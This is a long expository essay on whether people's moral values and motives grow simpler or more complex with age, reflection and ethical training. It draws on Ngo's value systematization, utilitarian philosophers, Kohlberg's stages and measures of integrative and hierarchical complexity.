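# Whether Moral Motivation Grows Simpler or More Complex with Age and Expertise

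## The question and the ways to measure the complexity of values

Moral development is the change over a lifetime in how people think about right and wrong and how they act on it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes that infants who hit and bite their parents usually become children who think hitting is wrong. People's views keep changing through adolescence and adulthood. Psychologists and philosophers agree that this change happens but disagree about its direction. Some hold that as people grow older, reflect more or train in ethics, they come to care about fewer and more general things, while others hold that growth adds distinctions, exceptions and competing concerns.

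Both camps could cite the same behaviour as evidence. Suppose a man on a bus drops a banknote and doesn't notice. Psychologists have put a similar situation to children and teenagers. A girl of seven gives the note back because "it's his" and because her mother is watching. A boy of fifteen hesitates. The man looks well off, nobody else saw, and the boy would have to run after him. But he would hate to lose that much himself, and a friend he admires would think it shabby to keep the money, so he gives it back. A woman of fifty returns it without interrupting her phone call. If asked why, she would say that the man will want it.

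The verdict is the same in all three cases. The number of reasons rises from one or two to half a dozen, then falls to one. The motive changes from a mother's approval to a friend's good opinion mixed with sympathy, and then, perhaps, to plain concern for a stranger's loss. So anyone who says that moral growth makes people "simpler" has to specify whether they mean the verdict, the reasons or the motive. Even the woman's short answer is ambiguous, because she may care about only one thing here, or she may have settled the boy's questions thirty years ago and no longer need to go through them.

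### Judging and being moved

Moral judgment is a person's view of what is right, together with the reasoning behind it. Moral motivation is what moves the person to act morally. The two usually occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of someone who thinks it right to keep a promise and feels some pull to keep it. If she decides that a stranger's need matters more, the pull shifts to helping the stranger. The strength and source of that pull are separate questions. On the Humean theory, named after David Hume, a belief never moves anyone without a desire, and the desire behind a good deed might be for the neighbours' esteem, private advantage or the welfare of people one loves. Opponents of the theory think that a moral belief can move a person by itself or produce the desire it needs. Both sides accept that people often fail to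 do what they believe they ought to do.

What young children say they should do can differ widely from what they do. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won’t*, gave children at a Boston museum four scented stickers each. Some could share the stickers with a child who would visit later, while others only said how many they should share. In a second study, another group predicted how many they would share.

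| Age | Said they should give | Predicted they would give | Gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 |

Children of every age endorsed a roughly equal split, but only the oldest came close to making one. Weak willpower doesn't explain the gap, since the younger children predicted that they would keep more than half, and scores on two self-control tests did not account for the rise in sharing with age. When children explained what they had actually given, 20% of the youngest appealed to fairness or kindness, compared with 81% of the oldest (excluding answers too vague to classify). Smith and colleagues conclude that children know the norm by age three and give it more weight as they grow.

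That is a change in motivation with almost no change in the verdict. A four-year-old who wants the stickers and knows the fair split already has both concerns, and only their relative weight shifts, so the motivation becomes neither simpler nor more complex. However, the youngest group that actually shared had only eleven children, and all the children chose in front of the experimenter. The older ones may have cared more about fairness, or more about looking fair. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* points out that people do good to help others, to impress them and to feel good about themselves. People also behave better in public, so conduct alone does not settle what the motive was.

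Adults also act differently from how they say they would. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and let them spend it, up to £1 at a time, to reduce or stop electric shocks to another person. (The other person was an actor, and the shocks on the video screen were recordings.) On average they kept £12.52, while another 26 people who only read a description of the choice said they would keep £1.53. Most people surveyed beforehand had expected real stakes to make participants kinder. In a second study, richer descriptions brought imagined choices closer to real ones, so the bareness of the written version probably explains some of the difference, but the result is still a strong reason to be cautious about questionnaires.

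Across many studies, moral thought and conduct are linked, but only loosely. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes one explanation, in which a person must notice that a situation raises a moral question, judge what is right, choose it over the alternatives, and then persist. A failure at any step breaks the link. Moral identity, meaning how central morality is to a person's sense of who they are, also predicts behaviour only weakly. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, pooled 111 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. Squared, this means that about 5% of the differences in behaviour go along with differences in moral identity.

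This matters because much of the research on age concerns judgment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, the tradition of Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, the psychologists who founded the modern field, traces how people interpret and reason about moral problems and covers much less of personality and character. An interview about a dilemma can show which considerations a person can raise, but it gives only indirect evidence about which of them would have motivated the person on the bus.

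### Ends and means

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something the person wants as a means to something else. One terminal value can sit on top of a very large number of instrumental ones, as with a father who wants only that his daughter should do well:

- **His daughter's welfare** (terminal)
  - her health ← vaccinations, sleep, a dentist who is good with children
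  - her schooling ← a flat near the school ← a steady job ← a car that starts in winter
  - her friendships ← free weekends, a spare bed, good terms with the other parents

A hundred more entries could go below the top line without adding anything to it. Someone who watched the father for a week would see that he has many concerns, but if asked what they were all for, he would name only one.

Learning tends to lengthen the lower part of such a diagram. For instance, young people who come to understand the structural causes of inequality often become more favourable to redistribution, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats as old moral concerns applied in new ways. Someone with fewer ends may even need more means to achieve them. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests that simple values, such as those of utilitarianism, whose only goal is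 the greatest total welfare, might require more complex strategies.

Ngo also doubts that motives divide cleanly into ends and means, and uses the word "goals" for those that fall in between, such as a successful career or a good partner. A rough test of whether something is an end is to ask whether one would still want it if it led to nothing further, but people may answer inaccurately. Greenberg (2018), in *Value traps and how to avoid them*, argues that most of us have several intrinsic (terminal) values and don't know what all of them are. A survey in which people list their terminal values may therefore measure how well they know themselves at each age rather than how many values they have.

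### Five things to count

"Complexity" can refer to at least five quantities, and each can rise or fall without the others.

| Quantity | What a rise would look like | What a fall would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal values | Someone who was honest only to stay out of trouble comes to want honesty for itself as well. | Someone who prized honesty for itself comes to want it only because it helps people. |
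| Considerations used in a judgment | The passenger thinks about the owner's need and her own effort, where she once thought only "it's his". | She stops asking whether the owner is rich. |
| Links between considerations (integration) | She can say how great a need would outweigh ownership. | She mentions need and ownership but no longer relates them. |
| Dimensions needed to predict choices | The size of the sum no longer predicts whether she returns it; one must also know who lost it. | The owner's identity stops making any difference. |
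| Description length | A full account of her conduct needs more rules and more exceptions. | One rule replaces ten and gets few cases wrong. |

Psychologists have a standard score that covers both considerations and the links between them. *Conceptual/integrative complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992) describes how trained readers rate a passage of speech or writing, usually from 1 to 7. Differentiation means seeing more than one dimension of an issue or more than one perspective on it. Integration means connecting them, for example by describing a trade-off, so it requires differentiation. "It's his, so give it back" would score at the bottom. "It's his, but the finder may need it more" would score higher because it shows differentiation, and an explanation of how the finder's need bears on the owner's claim would score higher still.

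The score measures the structure of reasoning, not its content, so a subtle defence of theft can rate higher than a blunt defence of honesty. Suedfeld and colleagues treat a reference to a higher-order concept that covers the separate considerations as one sign of integration. A person who brings six values under one principle, and explains how, may therefore end up with fewer terminal values and a higher complexity score. One researcher could correctly report that this person's values had become simpler, and another that the person's thinking had become more complex.

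Counting dimensions starts from choices and leaves explanations aside. A forecaster might give each option a score such as

score = *a* × (gain to self) − *b* × (harm to others)

and predict that the person will take the option with the higher score. The weights *a* and *b* describe how much each thing matters to that person. If a third term, say for whether the victim is a friend, improves the forecasts of new choices, the person's choices have at least three dimensions. If it doesn't, two are enough for that set of choices. The proviso is important, because an experiment that varies only money and electric shocks can never detect a concern for loyalty. On this measure, the shift among the sticker-sharing children could be a change in the weights with the number of terms left as it was.

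Description length is the number of bits needed to state a set of rules together with the cases they get wrong. Because those cases are included, a short rule with many exceptions does not count as simple. Some writers on AI hold that human values would have a long description by any such measure. *Complexity of value* sets out the thesis that what is good has no simple core and depends on many independent parts. Description length also depends on which concepts are already available. An adult who has the concept of consent can state in one sentence what a child would need a list of separate prohibitions to cover. Ngo likewise holds that the simplicity of values depends on the concepts a mind already uses to understand the world. A person's values might therefore become shorter to state because the person has learned more, even if what they care about has not changed.

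### What a comparison of ages can establish

Most studies of age are cross-sectional, meaning they test people of different ages once, at about the same time. Differences between the age groups may therefore reflect when people grew up rather than how they changed with age. This is a small problem for Smith and colleagues, who compared children aged three to eight, because the oldest and youngest were only five years apart and grew up in much the same world. It is a bigger problem when comparing people aged 25 and 75. If the older group puts more weight on obedience, the cause may be fifty more years of living or a childhood among parents and teachers who prized obedience. Younger generations do reject some of their elders' moral views, so researchers always need to address the second explanation.

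A longitudinal study tests the same people more than once, which shows how individuals change. It takes years and loses participants, often not at random, so those who remain may be unusually healthy, settled or conscientious. Practice with the test can also raise later scores. If everyone in the study was born in the same year, the researchers cannot easily separate the effects of ageing from those of events that the whole group lived through. Following several generations at once partly solves this problem.

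Language can distort the results of either design. Vocabulary keeps growing well into adult life, and researchers infer the complexity of people's thinking largely from their words. Suedfeld and colleagues report that complexity scores rise with the number of words, the length of sentences and the use of long words, although these account for only a small part of the variation. Writing scores higher than speech, and prepared answers score higher than hurried ones, so a comparison of teenagers' interviews with adults' essays would favour the adults regardless of how either group reasoned about ethics. People's scores are also much more stable within one subject than across subjects, so someone who reasons elaborately about prisons may reason simply about lying. Some of the studies of age available in 1992 found that complexity rose across the lifespan up to a point, while others found that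 older people were more simplistic than younger ones.

More recent work suggests the language problem is serious but not hopeless. In *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions*, Madl and Cook-Greuter (2026) studied a test in which people finish sentences and experts rate the maturity of the answers. Among 444 adults, a computer measure of language complexity correlated at 0.74 with the experts' ratings, the highest of the nine indicators they tried. This may be because mature thought needs complicated sentences or because raters give such sentences too much credit. Word choice alone does not explain the ratings. In another sample, a program that used only the words people chose identified the right stage 35.8% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the most common stage. A careful comparison of ages would still control for verbal ability and answer length,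 and would compare what people say with what they choose.

### Four views of moral growth

Value systematization is Ngo's term for coming to treat one's earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Those who expect this to happen think that reflection brings many values under a few. Kohlberg held that moral reasoning advances through a fixed order of stages towards a single principle of justice. Domain theorists hold that even young children distinguish welfare and fairness from social rules and from private choices, and that growing up makes people better at weighing these concerns when they conflict. Particularists in moral philosophy hold that a mature person sees what matters in the case at hand, and that no set of principles could specify this in advance.

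## The view that reflection reduces many values to a few

When two moral rules conflict, people often decide by asking which choice would do more good. Utilitarians have long taken this as a sign that welfare may have been the point of the rules all along, and that anyone who reflected for long enough would see that. Ngo's account of value systematization makes a similar claim about any set of values and any broader value that might cover them.

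### The utilitarian ancestors

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, tried to show that people who follow common-sense morality are utilitarians without knowing it. Honesty, courage and the other virtues usually make people happier, but he thought the details of how people apply them were better evidence. Utility explains why people expect more courage from a soldier than from a priest, and why they don't expect full candour from a diplomat with secrets to keep. When two people disagree about how far a rule extends, each argues that their own reading does more good, even if both think the rule self-evident. People also turn to utility when two rules of equal standing conflict.

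Sidgwick compared the move to utilitarianism with the move from trained instinct to a science-based technique. He called utilitarianism the ["adult and not the germinal form of Morality"](#), referring mainly to how whole societies develop.

Sidgwick found that earlier peoples were less aware than later ones of any link between their rules and happiness. He credited progress partly to better foresight and partly to wider sympathy. Wider sympathy adds to what a person cares about, so simplification was not the only change he described. He also admitted that utility and common sense do not match perfectly, so anyone who adopts utilitarianism has to give up part of common-sense morality. A perfect match would have made utilitarianism pointless in practice, since adopting it would change nobody's conduct.

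R. M. Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, started from a small dilemma. He has promised his children a picnic on the river at Oxford when a lifelong friend arrives from Australia, free for that afternoon only and hoping to see the colleges. Hare thinks people handle such cases at two levels:

- **Intuitive thinking** uses fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, backed by strong feelings. They have to be simple because nobody could learn very complicated ones, and because a useful rule must cover many situations that differ in detail.
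- **Critical thinking** looks for a judgment that one could accept for every exactly similar case, whichever person's place one occupied. Hare argues that this leads to the verdicts of act-utilitarianism, the view that one should always choose the act with the best overall results.

Critical thinking resolves conflicts between the simple principles, and it also determines which of them are worth teaching.

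Hare's single method of critical thinking may produce extremely long rules, because critical principles can be of "unlimited specificity". Only an "archangel", his name for a being with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, could manage with critical thinking alone. Ordinary people have too little time and tend to bias the calculation in their own favour, so they need simple principles built into their characters. Hare imagines hiding a refugee in his luggage at the Berlin Wall and lying to the guards about it. He is sure that he ought to lie, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he didn't feel guilty. On this account, reflection gives a good person one standard for justifying conduct but leaves them with many motives.

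Other utilitarians argue that some moral intuitions should lose their authority once people understand where they came from. Most people would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Peter Singer, in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), suggests that this difference evolved in small groups, where people could only commit violence at close quarters. He sees no moral importance in that history and concludes that pushing the stranger would also be right. He thinks the judgment that one death is less tragic than five does seem to have a rational basis.

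The psychologist Joshua Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, extends the argument to deontology, the family of theories based on rights and duties. He regards much of it as a rationalisation of alarm-like emotions. He compares this to a woman called Alice, who explains her verdicts on dates by their wit, kindness or self-absorption, but whose choices depend only on height, since she has liked everyone over six foot four and nobody shorter. If people explain their moral judgements in the same way, some of the complexity that researchers find in those explanations is absent from their motives.

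Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, point out that the trolley cases do not show which intuition is mistaken. People may be too sensitive to physical contact in the footbridge case, or not sensitive enough in the switch case. Greene accepts this and relies on the broader argument that conscious reasoning handles unfamiliar problems better than automatic emotion does. That argument favours utilitarianism only if utilitarian verdicts come from reasoning, which the usual dilemmas cannot establish. Someone who would flip the switch to save five people, but would also flip it to save only one, is showing a preference for acting rather than concern for how many people are saved. Dale and Gawronski use a mathematical model that separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for acting or not acting. They argue that its findings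 undermine Greene's division between emotional and reasoned judgments.

Even if Singer and Greene are right, they describe a different way to reach fewer values than Sidgwick does. He brings the old rules under a broader aim, whereas they use debunking arguments to reject some of them.

### Simplicity against conservatism

*Value systematization* begins with how theories organise beliefs. Newton's mechanics became a special case of relativity, and evolutionary theory explained many animal behaviours as traits that helped animals reproduce. Such a theory can also change the ideas it organises. Ngo notes that before Darwin, people had a vague notion, mixed up with theology, that organisms suited their environments, and that they understood fitness differently afterwards.

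Ngo thinks something similar happens when people systematize their values, and some of the older values may survive only as means to a broader one. Scientists have to balance simplicity against fit with the data. In Ngo's account, people systematizing their values have to balance simplicity against keeping what they already care about, and he calls the pull towards keeping it conservatism. Simplicity can far outweigh conservatism. For example, someone who becomes a utilitarian and values honesty only for its effects may start lying whenever a lie is useful.

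Singer rejects the comparison with science. Scientists can't discard observations without explaining how the errors arose, but he thinks a moral theory could reject every common intuition and still be the best answer to what people ought to do. His objection is about how people should reason, whereas Ngo is describing how their values change. Ngo's description does need conservatism, a tendency to keep existing values. Thane Ruthenis points out in a comment on Ngo's essay that the simplest values are no values at all, so something must stop a mind that prefers simplicity from discarding all its values.

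Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians begin with much the same intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about welfare. He thinks the view attracts people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism, because it requires them to accept many conclusions that others find repugnant. Another commenter objects that utilitarianism is only an "attempted" systematization and sacrifices too much. Description length makes this objection more precise. "Produce the most welfare" is a short rule, but if a person could not accept its verdict in hundreds of cases, the rule and its list of exceptions may be longer than the morality they replaced.

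In his other examples, people give up less. They may extend their concern for themselves and those around them to a much larger group. This removes the distinction between insiders and outsiders but adds many people whose interests can clash. They may also combine separate worries about harm to nature into an identity as an environmentalist. This example is weaker because the identity may be little more than a label, and an environmentalist still has to decide whether to support a wind farm that kills birds.

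In his last moral example, Ngo suggests that many Westerners have come to treat the moral foundations of fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity as means to preventing harm, which would explain why they seldom condemn strange but harmless acts. Greene cites a survey in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked about a person who breaks a promise to visit their dead mother's grave. In each city, between 3% and 7% of adults of high socioeconomic status wanted someone to stop or punish this. Among adults of low status, the figure ranged from 20% in Philadelphia to 57% in Recife, Brazil. In every group, children condemned the act more often than adults.

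Greene concludes that education, westernisation and growing up are all associated with more consequentialist judgment, in which people judge acts by their results. The compression view would predict the difference between children and adults. However, the large gaps between adults show that these judgments depend heavily on schooling and culture, and adults who don't condemn a broken promise may never have cared much about keeping such promises. To show that concern about harm had absorbed another value, researchers would need to find people who once held that value for its own sake and trace how it changed.

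### Values that become narrower

Ngo also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which values become more specific. Someone who wanted to do good in general may come to care mainly about particular causes. An interest in a successful career may narrow to a few specific ambitions, and an interest in friendship to a few friends.

Generalising and forgetting can work together. Suppose someone has ten values and brings nine of them under one general value. The tenth is now one of only two, so forgetting it would simplify the person's values considerably, leaving just one.

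Including concretization makes the account more realistic but harder to test. It can explain broader values as systematization and narrower ones as concretization, so it predicts nothing unless it specifies when each will happen. Ngo partly addresses this for AI systems, suggesting that if training rewards only one instance of a broad value, that instance may replace the value. By analogy, we would expect people's values to narrow if they spend decades on one cause and to broaden if they keep meeting unfamiliar moral problems.

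Ngo warns against concluding too much from moral examples. People rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food, and he suspects the urge is strongest in morality. One commenter limits the claim further, to modern, educated Westerners. On that view, science taught people to look for systems, and they then applied the habit to their values. Haidt's survey fits this explanation too, because the adults who condemned least had the most education and money.

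### Reasons to simplify that do not make it an improvement

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, offered four possible reasons people simplify their morality, none of which requires the simpler values to be better.

One proposed reason that reflection reduces many values to a few is that explicit reasoning has limited capacity. To reason with their values step by step, people must put them into words or symbols, and they can handle only a few at a time. This shortened version may leave out much of what they care about.

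Another explanation is status. Philosophers may gain standing for theories that are simple and agree with many intuitions, so the profession would produce simple theories whether or not morality is simple. Dai sees a similar pressure in everyday life, where people compete to show that they hold approved values. Others can recognise a short list of principles more easily than a subtle character.

Finally, he suggests that people carry over a taste for simplicity from factual questions, where it works well. If most of someone's guesses about the sizes of shapes agree with the formula for area, the few that disagree are probably mistakes. In ethics, the same habit would lead people to treat a stubborn intuition as an error just because it doesn't fit the pattern. That is reasonable if there is a moral truth that intuitions can be wrong about. But if values are simply what a person cares about,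 the intuition may reflect one more thing they care about.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If status drives simplification, philosophers' public theories should be simpler than their private choices. If simplification comes from the limits of explicit reasoning, people should show simpler values when they have to justify a decision than when they just make one.

### Whether a conflict needs a new value or a decision

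Ngo expects systematization mainly because conflicts between separate values have no clear answer. Ruthenis disagrees, arguing that people who live by several rules may hesitate when the rules clash, but they still act, and their choice reveals which rule mattered more to them. He represents this as maximising a sum, *u*₁ + *u*₂, where each term measures how well an act serves one value. In Hare's dilemma, suppose the picnic scores 5 for keeping promises and 0 for friendship, while the tour of the colleges scores 0 and 7. Hare should give the tour because its total is higher, and he can decide this while keeping both values and without adding a third.

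Ngo replies that this leaves the problem unsolved, because the answer depends on whether the friend's afternoon was worth 7 or 4, and upbringing never settled that. The trolley cases show how hard it is to fill such gaps while keeping every intuition. Some philosophers proposed that pushing the stranger is wrong because it uses him as a means. Singer describes a variant in which the side track loops back towards the five, and a large man lying on it would stop the trolley with his body. Diverting the trolley uses him as a means too, yet most people approve of it.

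Hare thought it was circular to settle a conflict between intuitions by relying on intuition, and complained that philosophers who speak of weighing them never explain how. Hooker (2009), in *Sidgwick and Common–Sense Morality*, suggests making the plural view more attractive by treating its principles as pro tanto considerations, meaning reasons that count for something but can be outweighed. The promise and the friendship then no longer contradict each other. Hare's question about how to weigh them remains, but a person might answer it by learning from cases, without adopting a more general value.

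A commenter on Ngo's essay describes how that could work. Someone can add an exception whenever two rules clash, and over time the rules become more finely grained and intuitive, as they do for chess experts. Another commenter replies that chess has one overriding aim, winning. An expert learns to weigh more considerations in pursuit of that same aim. The two sides disagree about whether morality also has a single aim, so the comparison with chess can't settle the disagreement.

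Resolving a single conflict between two values requires only a decision. Resolving a series of conflicts consistently requires a ranking or a set of weights, but the person can still want both values for their own sakes. A new, broader value becomes attractive when someone also wants clear answers in unfamiliar cases and a short explanation of those answers. Ngo accepts a similar condition, expecting people to systematize insofar as they value simplicity or want well-defined preferences across a wide range of situations. How much ordinary people want either is an empirical question. Greene reports that new ethics students often find it obvious that one should do the most good, until they hear about the footbridge case. They then defend the stranger's rights, until they hear a version in which the trolley threatens to set off a nuclear bomb.

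### A simple theory and a divided person

A further objection is that systematization may change only what people say. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, doubts that many self-described hardcore utilitarians are utilitarians. He sees them more as people whose somewhat confused verbal side fights, and sometimes suppresses, other parts of themselves. Someone else compares a written theory of one's values to a map. A person can follow the map where it is wrong, but will probably feel bad afterwards because they still hold the values it left out.

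The divided utilitarian is the reverse of Alice, giving one reason but having many motives. This would not have troubled Hare, who wanted people to keep feeling the pull of simple principles even after deciding to override them. But if he is right, reflection can simplify a person's moral theory almost completely while barely changing what motivates them.

Ngo distinguishes two levels of systematization. Low-level systematization happens without deliberate thought, as when a child who has seen a dozen cats forms the concept of a cat. High-level systematization relies on abstract reasoning, and he notes that some people do far more of it than others of similar intelligence. Ngo has also suggested that fear of death may organize many earlier fears largely unconsciously, while people construct utilitarianism consciously. This partly answers Kulveit, because motives could become simpler without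 any theory.

### Predictions about age, expertise and reflection

The view makes different predictions depending on whether reflection simplifies motives or only the theories people state.

| Change | If motives become simpler | If only stated theories become simpler |
|---|---|---|
| Growing older | People come to want as means some things they once wanted for their own sake. | People explain themselves with fewer principles but choose much as before. |
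| Training in ethics | One principle predicts ethicists' choices better than other people's. | Ethicists' theories are simpler than their conduct. |
| Reflecting for longer | Intuitions that conflict with the principle weaken. | People overrule those intuitions but feel them as strongly as before. |

Age should matter less than schooling and habits of reflection. The trade-off Ngo describes isn't tied to age, and someone who reaches seventy without wanting a general answer to moral questions has no particular reason to have found one. Differences between age groups should therefore shrink when researchers compare people who are similar in both schooling and reflection. Among people who do reflect, the reduction to fewer values should be greatest in those who care most about simplicity, and greater in ethics than in matters such as food.

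The clearest test would be to study people who once valued honesty for itself and now say it matters only for its effects. If their motives have changed along with their theory, they should be able to tell a useful lie without reluctance. Hare would expect them to tell the lie but feel guilty about it.

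## Kohlberg's view: stages that lead towards a single principle

Lawrence Kohlberg agreed with the utilitarians that mature moral thinking rests on one principle, but he disagreed about which. He wrote that virtue is one and that its name is justice. He also went further than Sidgwick or Hare by claiming that children everywhere move towards this principle by the same steps in the same order. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested that claim by interviewing people.

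### Piaget's broken cups

Kohlberg built on the work of Jean Piaget, who told children two stories and asked which boy was naughtier. John opens a door and knocks over fifteen cups he couldn't have known were behind it. Henry breaks one cup while climbing to reach some jam when his mother is out. According to *Moral Judgment*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, children under six usually chose John and older children chose Henry.

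Piaget concluded that young children see rules as fixed by adults and judge an act by the damage it does. By eleven or twelve, they see rules as agreements that a group can change, and they judge an act by what the person meant to do. He thought children learned this mainly from one another, because games among equals involve more give and take than life with parents.

Later experiments found that much younger children also care about intentions. Preschoolers are more likely to notice bad intentions when a film makes them obvious, and three-year-olds are less willing to help an adult they have seen try, and fail, to hurt someone. Piaget's younger children may have focused on the fifteen broken cups because the damage was easier to notice than the intention. If so, small children already care about both damage and intentions, and they learn to take account of whichever is less obvious.

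### One dilemma, six kinds of reasoning

Kohlberg started with 72 boys in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16, and gave them dilemmas to discuss. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) reproduces the best-known one. A woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half of that, and the druggist won't lower the price or wait for the rest. Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

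Kohlberg sorted the reasons people gave for their answers into six stages, and cared little whether the answers were yes or no. He grouped the stages into three pairs, which he called preconventional (1 and 2), conventional (3 and 4) and postconventional (5 and 6).

| Stage | Typical reasoning about Heinz | What the person takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | Stealing is bad because you get punished. | The rules of powerful people |
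| 2. Individual interests and exchange | He might steal it if he needs his wife at home, but prison could cost him more. | Each person's separate interests, and deals between them |
| 3. Good relationships | A loving husband would do it, and the druggist is greedy. | The motives and feelings of the people involved |
| 4. Social order | His motives were good, but there would be chaos if everyone with a good reason broke the law. | Society as a whole |
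| 5. Social contract and rights | Her right to live outranks property, though the judge should still give him a light punishment. | What any good society would protect, and fair ways of changing its laws |
| 6. Universal principles | Even the druggist would agree to save her if he didn't know whose place he would occupy. | Everyone's claims, considered impartially |

As people's reasoning develops, their verdict on the theft moves back and forth. Most children at stage 1 oppose it, most people at stage 3 defend it, and many at stage 4 oppose it again. A small child and a law-abiding adult may both say that stealing is against the law, but only the adult can explain what laws are for.

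Kohlberg thought that people construct each stage for themselves when an argument exposes a gap in their thinking. His student Moshe Blatt tried to prompt this in classrooms. In one of Blatt's stories, a stranger refuses to lend Mr Jones a car to take his injured son to hospital, because the stranger has an appointment. One pupil felt that the stranger had done wrong, but another pointed out that he had broken no law. The first pupil could not answer because he had not yet separated legal from moral wrong. In Blatt's first experiment, more than half of the pupils moved up a full stage after twelve weekly discussions. Later attempts usually produced gains of a third of a stage or less.

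### More perspectives under fewer principles

The developmental psychologist Heinz Werner held that development involves both differentiation and hierarchic integration, which organises the separate parts within a larger whole. Kohlberg thought his stages involved both.

Kohlberg's example of differentiation was the value of life. At stage 1, people tie it to what authorities value. At later stages they tie it to how useful the person is to them, then to affection, then to the person's place in a social order. By stage 5 they have separated it from all of these and value life for its own sake. One young man at this stage said that Heinz should save even a stranger, because anyone who values life consistently must value every life.

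Kohlberg's boy at first thinks that a wife is worth saving because she looks after the children, and later thinks that her life matters in itself. This is the reverse of what happens to honesty in Ngo's example of the utilitarian. If the boy's motives changed along with his reasons, he gained a terminal value, but the interview shows only his reasons.

Integration appears in how people treat arguments from earlier stages. Someone at stage 4 still understands that Heinz meant well but puts the needs of society first. The psychologist James Rest tested the idea by giving adolescents arguments from different stages. They understood the lower-stage arguments but disliked them, and preferred the highest-stage argument they heard, even when they didn't fully understand it.

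Stage 6 takes integration furthest. Kohlberg borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing which position in society they will hold. The druggist might turn out to be the dying woman, so he too would put life before property. Stage 6 has the fewest principles, with only equal respect for every person, but it demands the most perspective-taking because applying that principle requires imagining the situation from everyone's position.

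However, people who imagine themselves in everyone's place can reach different principles. A similar exercise led Hare to utilitarianism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers were annoyed when Kohlberg's research appeared to confirm Kant's ethics and disconfirm its rivals. The principle also does not settle every case. When some of Kohlberg's students applied stage 6 to a decision about abortion, they concluded that the answer would have to depend on the situation.

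### Measuring complexity without looking at the morality

Michael Commons (2007), in *Introduction to the Model of Hierarchical Complexity*, offers a way to make "higher" precise. He distinguishes two kinds of complexity:

- **Horizontal complexity** is the number of yes-or-no questions in a task. Reporting how two pennies landed takes two, or 2 bits.
- **Hierarchical complexity** is the number of levels on which a task is organised. An action is one order higher than others if it is defined in terms of them and organises them in a way that is not arbitrary and that they could not achieve alone.

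His example is 3 × (4 + 1). To solve it, someone who can add and multiply must also know how to combine the two operations. The rule for combining them applies to adding and multiplying themselves, so using it is one order higher than doing either.

The same idea applies to moral arguments. In another of Kohlberg's dilemmas, Joe has earned and saved some money, and the question is whether he should refuse to give it to his father. The invented answers below all take Joe's side. The psychologist Theo Dawson and a colleague matched the orders to the stages in their research.

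| Order (Kohlberg's stage) | Answer | What it organises |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete (2) | "Joe did the work, so he keeps the money." | Particular people and what they did |
| Formal (3) | "If his father takes it, Joe won't trust him any more." | One abstract idea, fairness, linked to another, trust |
| Systematic (4) | "A father has authority because he has to support and guide his son. Taking the money goes against that, so he has no right to it." | Several such links, joined in a system of family roles |
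| Metasystematic (5) | "Parents and governments have authority only while they respect the people under it." | Two systems, compared and brought under one principle |

The last answer has the most levels of organisation but is shorter than the one before. In *Layers of Structure* (Jean Piaget Society, 2001), Dawson explains that people summarise the operations of one order as single concepts at the next. This gives them fewer things to keep in mind at once and leaves room for a more complex argument. An answer's hierarchical complexity can therefore rise while the number of separate considerations in it falls.

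This creates a problem for anyone scoring short answers. Dawson asked eight expert raters to score a remark that education makes life richer because it opens your mind to more things. One noted that "richer" and "open mind" could stand for more advanced ideas, but found nothing in the remark to show they did. All eight placed the remark at the formal order. The woman on the bus would get a low score for the same reason.

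Unlike Kohlberg's method, Commons's doesn't require raters to match answers to a list of moral concepts. Yet when Dawson and her colleagues compared the two on 378 moral interviews with people aged 5 to 86, the scores had a correlation of 0.92, after correcting for measurement error. A person's place on Kohlberg's scale therefore depends mostly on how they organise their ideas. They could presumably climb most of the scale with some other value in place of justice.

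The two methods agree less often on simple answers. In a set of 637 interviews, their scores were within half an order of each other 84% to 89% of the time at stage 3 and above, but only 50% to 61% of the time below stage 3. Dawson thinks Kohlberg described the early stages badly because his youngest boys were already ten.

### Twenty years of interviews

In the first studies to follow the same teenagers over time, most stayed at the same stage or moved up by one, but some seemed to skip a stage and others went backwards. These exceptions were a problem for Kohlberg. He decided that his scoring relied too much on what people said and too little on how they reasoned, and he began rewriting the scoring manual.

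Colby, Kohlberg, Gibbs and Lieberman published the main test of the new version in 1983. They had developed it on seven boys from the original Chicago sample and then applied it to 51 others. Researchers had interviewed these boys every three or four years for 20 years. Crain reports that none of the 51 skipped a stage and that about 6% showed signs of regression. Four other longitudinal studies gave similar results, although two found regression in up to 15% of people.

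| Age | Main stages in the 1983 study |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 and 2 |
| 14 to late teens | 3, with some 4 |
| 20s and 30s | 4 becomes the most common |
| 36 | Still only a few people at 5 |

In Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, the share of stage 3 reasoning rose and then fell, while stage 4 grew steadily. Stage 5 first appeared in the mid-twenties and never became common.

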